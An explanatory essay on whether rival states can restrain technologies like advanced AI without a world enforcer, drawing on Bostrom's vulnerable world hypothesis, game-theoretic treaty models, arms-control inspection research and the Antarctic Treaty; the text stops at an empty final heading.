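# Technological restraint among rival states without a world enforcer

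## Whether rivals can hold back a technology with nobody above them

Technological restraint is a state's decision not to develop, deploy or spread a technology that it could pursue and might gain from. A government can impose restraint on firms and citizens within its country, but there is no world enforcer, meaning a body or state able to compel every other state to comply. Even so, rival states have kept weapons out of Antarctica, renounced biological and chemical weapons, phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Some such arrangements have lasted for generations, while others, such as the limits on warships between the two world wars, collapsed within about fifteen years.

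This history now matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people think humanity can avoid irreversible mistakes with advanced AI only if one state or world body first gains the power to stop everyone else. Others think rivals can avoid such mistakes among themselves, as they sometimes have before, and that concentrating power would itself be dangerous.

### What it means to keep options open

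Keeping options open means putting off irreversible steps until people have answered the questions those steps would settle. Most uses of AI can be reversed. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic program, for example, can drop it the next year. But if a government handed command of its armed forces to AI systems that no person could later overrule, it would permanently settle how far to trust such systems with war before anyone had worked out the answer. If officials discovered ten years later that the systems misjudged threats or favoured whoever configured them, they would need force to take back command, and the systems would control the armed forces.

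A state could avoid this step without giving up military AI by letting the same systems advise its officers, as long as the officers can still refuse in practice. But if machines decide faster than people, a state that leaves its officers in charge may fear defeat by a rival that doesn't.

President Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent for a shared limit when they agreed that their countries would not give AI systems control of nuclear weapons. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as the one topic where something like international regulation of AI has begun. The agreement covers only nuclear weapons, so the handover just described could still happen in the rest of the armed forces.

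### Bostrom's argument for an enforcer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the present world order may be too weak to handle future technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

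A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have discovered the same method, and eventually somebody with a grudge would have used it on a city. Bostrom thinks people avoided this through luck rather than wise policy.

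How much damage a black ball does depends on the political order it arrives in. Bostrom calls the existing one the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three parts:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everybody condemns.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
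3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world output lasting over a decade.

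A technology could lead to catastrophe by putting cheap bombs in private hands, but for rival states the more important danger is a technology that gives powerful actors strong incentives to do something ruinous. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped fairly unharmed, and fear of the other's attack could have pushed either side to strike.

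Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to the dilemma with AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to build superintelligent machines, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

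Bostrom considers four responses. Stopping technology altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, itself a catastrophe. Holding back particular technologies makes more sense, and so does slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones, but if protection stays harder than destruction, this only delays the danger. Changing people's motives would do little against small groups, since a single remaining fanatic might be enough. It is more promising with a handful of states, though Bostrom thinks it would be difficult to bring about. A safe first strike would worry people less if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

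That leaves policing and global governance. To police individuals, Bostrom imagines every citizen wearing a device that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. It would be little use against states, because the governments themselves have the incentive to do harm. They have nothing to hold them to an agreement when they have strong reasons to defect, meaning to break a shared restraint, openly or in secret. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance "the solution becomes trivial". It would be to forbid the destructive use and send in inspectors, as intrusively as necessary.

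Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue that rival states cannot count on cooperating once a danger is plain. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat. Scrapping most of the weapons would have reduced that threat and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Agreements also take years to negotiate, and a new technology might not leave that much time. In a note, Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample, since this treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals solved the problem it addressed.

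### What Bostrom leaves open, and the main objection

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should feel confident it is false. If it were true, civilisation would not necessarily be doomed. He stops short of calling for a world surveillance state. His argument gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely, and people would still have to weigh it against the reasons on the other side.

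Bostrom asks what it would take to have a general ability to survive whatever we invent, and a particular technology might need much less. The success or failure of one treaty therefore doesn't settle whether his hypothesis is true. Past cases can indicate how much central power was needed to restrain a given kind of technology, which is what is in dispute about AI.

The main objection is that an enforcer strong enough to keep options open could also close them. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and that, if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Creating the enforcer could itself be irreversible, which makes the objection especially awkward for anyone who wants to keep options open. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risks, uses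 the term "response risk" for the chance that remedies proposed against catastrophe do net harm, and points to many historical precedents. An enforcer with the power to prevent a disaster also might not use that power to do so.

Bostrom's reply is partial. Designers could build a surveillance system that operates only with the consent of several independent parties, and a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. Bostrom leaves the question of how likely this is in practice to further work. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but looks for forms of safety that would preserve most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and admits to struggling with how to achieve them. Nielsen also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any set of capabilities is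 extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nobody knows which hypothesis is closer to the truth, and Nielsen allows for a range of positions between them.

### The case against inevitability

Much of the pessimism about rivals rests on a simpler belief, that people will build any sufficiently valuable technology whatever anyone decides. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, holds that humanity "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of present choices. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its argument at length to rebut it. Mechanize grants that governments have constrained nuclear power, but says this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. It considers nuclear weapons the proper test, since they have no substitute, and points out that many countries built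 and stockpiled them. Drago answers that the position is unfalsifiable if its defenders can call any technology that people resisted "not decisive" after the fact.

Bostrom also proposed a more careful version, the "technology completion conjecture", which Anders Sandberg examines in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. This may well be true, but it concerns the whole future, so it is compatible with delays of decades or centuries. Keeping options open requires only that restraint last until people have answered the relevant questions.

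Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the broadest case that restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Small obstacles can delay a valuable technology even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought".

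Grace also doubts that coordination has to look like a world government or a grand treaty. If a technology is bad for whoever builds it, then accurate information may be enough, in the way that people everywhere manage not to eat sand. Stigma can do the work too, and so can similar laws that grow up separately in different countries. (Whether AI is in fact bad for whoever builds it first is a separate question, and Grace argues that the answer is less obvious than talk of an arms race implies.)

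Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, tried to estimate the value of what people have forgone. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and no country has done it. Korzekwa cautions that most of the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so it isn't clear that any single actor was tempted by a trillion dollars rather than by ten billion.

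A second weakness, more serious for rival states, is that many of Grace's examples involve a government restraining its own firms and scientists. The vaccine makers, for instance, had a regulator above them. These examples are good evidence that economic pressure can be resisted, but much weaker evidence about states that fear one another and have nobody above them. A few examples do concern such states. Countries have largely refrained from genetically modifying humans without any explicit agreement, although Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. That figure is striking beside Mechanize's chosen test, though the superpowers held some 70,000 warheads between them at the peak in 1986. Maas also thinks that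 AI lacks several of the features that made past restraint easier.

### A scale and four tests

"Coordination" and "enforcement" cover very different amounts of central power. Cases of restraint become easier to compare on a scale of four steps:

1. Parallel restraint. Each state holds back alone, for its own reasons, with no treaty. Human genetic modification is an example, and the understanding between Biden and Xi is close to one.
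2. A treaty enforced only by its parties. States bind themselves in writing and may inspect one another, but if one of them cheats, the only penalty is whatever the others choose to do about it.
3. Great-power enforcement. A few strong states make the rest comply, through threats or rewards, while no one can do the same to them.
4. One world authority. A single body can compel every state, or a single state can.

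Bostrom's general solution is at the top of the scale. It could be a world government, but under the hypothesis a superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else would also suffice. Bostrom notes that such dominance would already amount to a kind of global governance. Grace's examples of norms and similar local laws are at the bottom. The dispute about AI is largely over how far up the scale the world would have to go.

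Where a case sits on the scale means little without knowing how hard the restraint was, so the strength of the temptation comes first. Giving up a useless weapon costs nothing. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and passed it up over harms that would mostly have fallen on others. That is stricter than restraint between rivals needs to be, since a state may also hold back from fear of what its rivals would do in return. But it asks the right thing, which is what the decision-maker stood to gain rather than what the world did. One has to judge this from what people believed at the time. As Verfassungsblog points out, once a state has dropped a technology, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. (Collections of cases have selection problems as well,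 even one as large as the list of about 160 candidates that Maas has compiled.)

Another measure is how long the restraint lasted, counting only the years when the states concerned could have broken it, since a ban on something nobody can yet build hasn't been tested.

How much harm the worst violation of a ban does matters more than whether anyone violated it. Sandberg, after surveying many attempts to ban or control technologies, concludes that "none of the bans have been watertight". This is tolerable for some technologies. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice the waste of one, so a ban that most countries obey prevents most of the harm. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a record of restraint with only a few lapses would not be reassuring.

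The last question is who enforced the restraint, which determines a case's step on the scale. The text of a treaty can be misleading on this point. Sandberg judges that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has depended on political pressure rather than the legal obligations it formally rests on. A single case can therefore be on two steps at once, with a treaty setting the rules and a few powerful states making others follow them.

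## When it pays each rival to keep holding back

A treaty will last without an outside enforcer if each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the others would respond to a breach. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties between states must be self-enforcing in this way because there is no world enforcer. Game theory can show when such a treaty is possible and what tends to break it.

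### How long a violation can stay hidden

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each decide whether to pursue a weapon. Each would most like to have it alone and least like to be the only one without it, but both would rather hold back together than race. If they decide only once, each is better off pursuing the weapon whatever the other does, so they race.

Rivals that deal with each other year after year can do better, because each can make its restraint conditional. It holds back for as long as the other does, and if it ever discovers a violation, it pursues the weapon for good. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Whether the threat is enough depends on five quantities:

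- R is what a state gets each year from mutual restraint.
- P is what it gets each year from mutual pursuit, which is less than R.
- T is what it gets each year while it cheats undetected, which is more than R.
- d is the weight it puts on next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.
- L is the detection lag in years, meaning the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other parties.

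A state that holds back for ever gets R every year. If it counts next year at d, the year after at d², and so on, this is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for L years and P in every year after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if

R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L

and this rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Take R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. If undetected cheating yields T = 5, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint survives a detection lag of six years but not seven. If cheating instead yields T = 20, the right side is 17/19, or about 0.895, and restraint survives a lag of one year (0.9) but not two (0.81).

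Restraint can last through longer lags if the rivals are more patient. At d = 0.99, it would hold with a lag of eleven years even under the larger temptation, T = 20. Fear of the race itself also helps. If mutual pursuit were dangerous enough to be worth −10 a year instead of 1, restraint would hold with a lag of five years even with T = 20 and d = 0.9.

The lag also has to include the time it takes to respond. The tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002 were public, so nobody had to detect them. But the European Union had to win a case at the World Trade Organization, and then an appeal, before it could retaliate, and its own tariffs were not due until December 2003. President Bush lifted the American tariffs shortly before that date. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts this as an example of a treaty working, since a credible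 threat was enough. He also suspects that the United States found it worthwhile to break the rules because retaliation took so long.

Suppose cheating yields a permanent lead that the other side can neither close nor punish. The cheater then gets T every year forever, so L is effectively infinite. For any d below 1, d^L falls to zero while (T − R)/(T − P) stays above zero, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. Patience even strengthens the incentive to cheat, because a patient state values a lasting advantage more. With T = 5 and R = 3, a permanent lead is worth 20 more than restraint at d = 0.9 and 200 more at d = 0.99.

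If such a lead is possible, and some people expect one from advanced AI, the rivals have to catch the attempt before it succeeds. The detection lag must therefore be shorter than the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to go from compliance to having the forbidden capability. If breakout takes two years and detection takes six months, the others have eighteen months to act.

### Why many states are harder than two

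This assumes that the injured state carries out its threat. Barrett doubts that it would in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). After a violation, both sides would gain by dropping the punishment and starting again, and nothing stops them from meeting to agree on this. A milder strategy called Getting Even avoids the problem. The offender resumes holding back while the other side takes a turn pursuing the weapon, and then both return to restraint. The injured state profits from this penalty, so it has no reason to waive it. Grim is the harshest punishment available within the game, so the lags calculated above are best cases.

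With many states, punishing a defector can hurt the punishers more than it is worth. Suppose each state can hold back one unit of some harmful activity. This costs the state 3.5, and every state, including the one that pays, gains 1. No state would do it alone, since it would pay 3.5 to get 1. Three states acting together would each get 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, so they would not bother either. Four would each get 0.5, and four is where the group stops growing:

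- If one of the four leaves, the remaining three do better by giving up than by carrying on. The state that left ends up with nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays.
- If a fifth state joins, each member gets 1.5. But the fifth can leave again knowing that the other four will carry on, and then it gets 4 for nothing, so it never joins.

The same holds however many states exist. If there were 100 and all of them held back, each would get 96.5. Instead, four members get 0.5 each and 96 outsiders get 4 each, for a combined 4 per cent of the possible total. The size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a ratio of 2.5 and get a group of three.

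A large group can be stable, but only when it has little to gain. If each state gave up 149 by holding back, instead of 3.5, holding back would be worthwhile only if 150 states did it, and the agreement would end if any one of them left. A world of 150 states could therefore sustain full cooperation, for a net gain of 1 each. If each gave up only 3.5, full cooperation would bring each state a net gain of 146.5, but only four would cooperate. Barrett concludes that cooperation among all the world's states is weakest when they would benefit from it most.

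The number four shouldn't be taken literally, because Barrett assumes identical states. Real states differ so much that a few of them may account for most of a problem, as the two superpowers did with nuclear warheads. The result also depends on which punishments states can use. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* argues that when the game is repeated, a compensation rule lets states negotiate a division of the best joint outcome and then keep to it.

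States can also punish a single offender by withholding something else from it, such as trade. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that trade is bilateral, so one country can retaliate against another without harming the rest, whereas a state that resumes polluting to punish a polluter harms everyone. This is why some economists would restrict trade with countries that refuse to join an environmental treaty.

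Barrett's model is also a reason to be wary of good compliance records. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and in 2008 Barrett described compliance with it as perfect, but it did not require any country to cut emissions. A useful treaty has to get the states that matter to join and comply, while requiring something they would not have done anyway.

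### When one defector is enough

Barrett's group of four still does some good, because each unit of restraint adds to the total. In a weakest-link problem, by contrast, the outcome depends on whichever state does least, so a single defector can spoil the result for everyone. Polio is an example, since any country where the virus survives can reinfect the others. A weapon that any one state could use to ruin the whole world would create another such problem.

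Suppose again that a state loses 3.5 by holding back, but that every state gets 10 if all of them hold back and nothing if any of them does not. A state that drops out saves 3.5 but loses 10, so no state wants to free-ride, and full restraint is self-enforcing among any number of states. A general failure to hold back is also self-enforcing, because a state that expects even one other to defect would lose 3.5 by holding back and gain nothing. For such states, assurance that the others will hold back matters more than punishment.

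A state that values the result at only 2, however, would defect. The others could persuade it to hold back with a side payment worth more than 1.5, in money, technology or security, which 99 other states could easily provide. It is much harder to buy off a government that expects to gain from the dangerous technology or doesn't believe in the danger.

Even very reliable states may not be reliable enough to prevent a weapon from being built. If 100 states could each build it, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping its promise not to, the chance that all would do so would be only about 37 per cent. With three such states, it would be about 97 per cent. The number of states able to defect therefore matters a lot in a weakest-link problem, and Bostrom's case for an enforcer is strongest where that number is large.

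### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rivals seldom agree to inspect each other thoroughly, although they should want to if short detection lags make restraint stable. In 2016 the world spent 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces, when rivals could in principle have kept the same balance of power at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating isn't a sufficient explanation, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. But someone who searches a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of monitoring can do both.

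In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. (They show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm.) In each period the watcher either starts a costly conflict, which could be a war or an arms race, or offers a way to divide whatever the two states dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in arms, which costs something and may fail. The watcher is more likely to detect the investment if it has inspectors there, but what they learn may also improve its prospects in a conflict.

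An agreement works by reward. The watcher offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. The most it can offer is what the two states save by avoiding conflict and arming. Leaving out discounting, the reward is enough to deter secret cheating if

Each rival does at least as well by holding back when (chance that the investment succeeds or the watcher detects it) × (what the agreement saves) ≥ (chance of success) × (gain from arming) − (cost of investing).

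Suppose that the agreement saves 10, that investing costs 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, and that success would bring 100. The watcher then needs about a 37 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period. If success would bring 200, it needs about 89 per cent.

If satellites and spies can provide the required monitoring, the states can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise they need inspectors, and the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or outbuild the other than keep the agreement. If an agreement requires more monitoring than is safe, the states won't make it.

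One result seems to contradict the earlier point about permanent leads. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side sees an attempt to cheat as soon as it begins and can respond just as it would have without a deal. The cheater gains no head start from having signed, and both sides lose what the agreement was saving them. But the state that expected to win the race must get at least as much from the agreement as it expected from racing. The proof also assumes that each period is so short that an attempt is unlikely to succeed within it, so the result doesn't cover a state that could acquire a decisive weapon before anyone had time to respond.

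Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, which together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The clearest is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

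Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft. Conscripts could return to civilian life and remain reserve soldiers, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. France therefore insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it wanted to hide this. If France had seen "the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

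The third setting is the Cold War. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but reached a similar agreement in the 1970s, after satellites had improved. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to monitor because they could move at night and escape the satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time, but later realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles relied on narrower checks. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

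The Iraqi recordings are strong evidence because they show the people concerned weighing the trade-off that the theory describes. The 1987 treaty is weaker support because the change was partly in the Soviet leaders' opinion. They came to think that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, it is hard to measure before they have agreed or refused. The 40 per cent figure covers all the arming in the three settings and doesn't show how much of it better inspection methods would have prevented.

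Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent inspector could help by reporting only whether a state is complying. The inspector would need access and trust but no power to compel anyone, so the parties would still have to enforce the agreement themselves. Trust is the hard part, as the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq showed.

### Which technologies rivals can check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology is dual use, with both civilian and military uses, so they look at two more specific features.

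Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. As that use spreads, an inspector is likely to come across more unrelated secrets.

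Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Technology | What they predict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement | Limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s and a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Agreement possible, often with intrusive inspections | Inspections of civilian nuclear plants, but no agreement on early rockets |
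| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Agreement possible if inspectors see little | Warship limits that relied on intelligence services, and limits on tanks and aircraft in Europe with restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | None on cyber weapons, recent drones or anti-satellite weapons, and a biological weapons treaty with serious verification problems |

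Only five of the 29 cases are in the dead zone and only two are in the easiest group, so the pattern alone doesn't prove much. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the technologies' ratings themselves, and they accept that many other things affect whether states agree. The records of particular negotiations are more persuasive. In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might expose other military and civilian secrets.

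Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so American negotiators demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the later agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give much of the credit to the changes in the rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasized the physical differences between the two kinds. The satellites and the rockets changed over the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

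## Antarctica: a continent kept free of weapons and mining

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and Russia have no formal claims but maintain that they have a basis for making them (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). A superpower that built a base in Antarctica would probably have put it on land that another state claimed, and the other superpower would have had a reason to build one too.

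American officials considered several responses. In *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, the CIA examined what Moscow might do if Washington asserted its own claims and then called a conference. In 1957 the State Department studied two arrangements that were more centralised: a condominium, in which several states would own the continent jointly, and a United Nations trusteeship. Boggs (1957) passed these on to the National Security Council's planners in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff didn't want the Soviet Union in any joint administration. According to a council record in ICAAD's online archive, they feared that Moscow might suggest the same scheme elsewhere.

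The United States eventually proposed a treaty that gave nobody authority over the continent. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the states that had done research there during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme, to negotiate it. The Antarctic Sun, the newspaper of the American research programme, describes nearly 18 months of preliminary talks before the formal conference opened in October 1959. On 1 December twelve states signed: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The treaty came into force in June 1961, once all twelve had ratified it.

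### What the twelve states agreed

Four articles do most of the work in the text that the United Nations published in 1961 as *The Antarctic Treaty*:

- Article I limits Antarctica to peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but lets states use soldiers and military equipment to support research.
- Article IV freezes the claims to territory.
- Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.
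- Article VII lets any consultative party send its own nationals to inspect any station at any time, or fly over any area. States must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance.

The consultative parties are the twelve original signatories and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica. They make decisions under the treaty, and a measure takes effect only if all of them approve it.

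Article IV made agreement possible by leaving the question of ownership open. A state that signs the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. To settle ownership, rival claimants would have had to divide land that each considered its own, and the superpowers would have had to accept or defeat claims they had never recognised.

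Every government could therefore sign without conceding anything. The freeze also removed much of the reason to race to build stations, since a new one no longer improved its builder's legal position and rivals didn't need to respond with their own. Claimants keep their claims without having to defend them, and everyone else can work anywhere on the continent. A state that openly broke the treaty would risk these benefits, which helps make the agreement self-enforcing. *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, a Time article from the period, described the plan as a "temporary freeze", but it has now lasted 65 years.

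The treaty's inspection article grants generous access for its time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to let Americans inspect its rocket sites, but it had already accepted unannounced inspections of its Antarctic stations. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which inspectors also learn how to attack what they inspect. That problem hardly arises at a polar research station, where an American would learn very little about how to attack the Soviet Union. Inspections have continued since then. For example, a Japanese team visited South Africa's station in 2010 (Walters 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*).

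### From regulated mining to a ban

The 1959 treaty doesn't mention minerals. After six years of negotiation, the consultative parties adopted a convention in June 1988 that would have allowed mining under regulation. It assumed that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment, and it could not come into force unless every state with a territorial claim joined.

On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention and would seek a complete ban on mining instead. Michel Rocard, the French prime minister, joined the initiative that August. Australia and France both had territorial claims, so either could have stopped the convention alone. The other states quickly changed course, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. They negotiated a replacement in just under a year and adopted it in Madrid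 on 4 October 1991. It came into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it.

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. According to *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (Australian Antarctic Program, 2016), the consultative parties reaffirmed the ban in a 2016 resolution, partly because this misunderstanding was so widespread.

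What changes in 2048, fifty years after the Protocol came into force, is the procedure for amending it. Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party. That route stays open afterwards, but any consultative party will also be able to call a conference to review the Protocol. If nobody asks for one, there will be no review. A conference could lift the ban only under these conditions:

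1. A majority of the Protocol's parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26.
3. The change must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.

Any one of the 26 states could therefore keep the ban in force by refusing to ratify a change. But if a conference adopts a change to the ban and that change has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later. Even if a conference voted in early 2048, no state could leave this way before 2053. A single state that wants to mine can't make leaving possible by itself, because a conference must first adopt a change, but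 a large majority blocked by one holdout could. A state that left would still belong to the 1959 treaty, which doesn't ban mining.

### How strong the temptation has been

Antarctica may have stayed free of weapons mainly because few governments wanted to put any there. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), a study of declassified American documents from the 1950s, notes an apparent lack of urgency about the subject. A base in Antarctica would have been expensive to supply and far from where the superpowers expected to fight.

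*Cold Calculations*, a history of the treaty's nuclear provisions, argues that no country opposed the ban on nuclear explosions more than the United States, which wanted to keep the option of using them for science. Southern Hemisphere states feared the effects on their own people and pressed the United States until it conceded. These weaker states changed a superpower's position without being able to compel it. However, the United States could still explode nuclear devices elsewhere, so it probably lost little by conceding.

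When cheating gains a state little, even slow detection is enough to deter it. In the earlier example, where restraint was worth 3 a year and undetected cheating 5, restraint held even when cheating took six years to detect. If undetected cheating is worth only 3.2 a year, restraint holds even when detection takes 22 years. Inspectors and aircraft would find an Antarctic military base far sooner. The military ban has therefore lasted a long time under very favourable conditions, and low temptation may explain its success as well as the treaty's design does.

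The mining ban has tested states' restraint even less. They could physically have broken it at any time since 1998, but ice, distance and the lack of ports would have made it very hard to profit from a mine. In 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral explorer, said it had identified potential oil and gas resources of 70 billion tons, or about 500 billion barrels, off East Antarctica. That would meet world oil demand for nearly 14 years, at roughly 100 million barrels a day. But "potential resources" are an estimate of what might be there, and much of it might never be worth extracting.

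If extraction becomes cheaper or oil scarcer, the temptation will grow. Other states would have plenty of warning, since a mine or an oil platform takes years to build and is very hard to hide. It is less clear how they would respond. The treaty sets no penalty for a violation, and they might be reluctant to confront a great power over a remote oilfield.

### Russian surveys and Chinese plans

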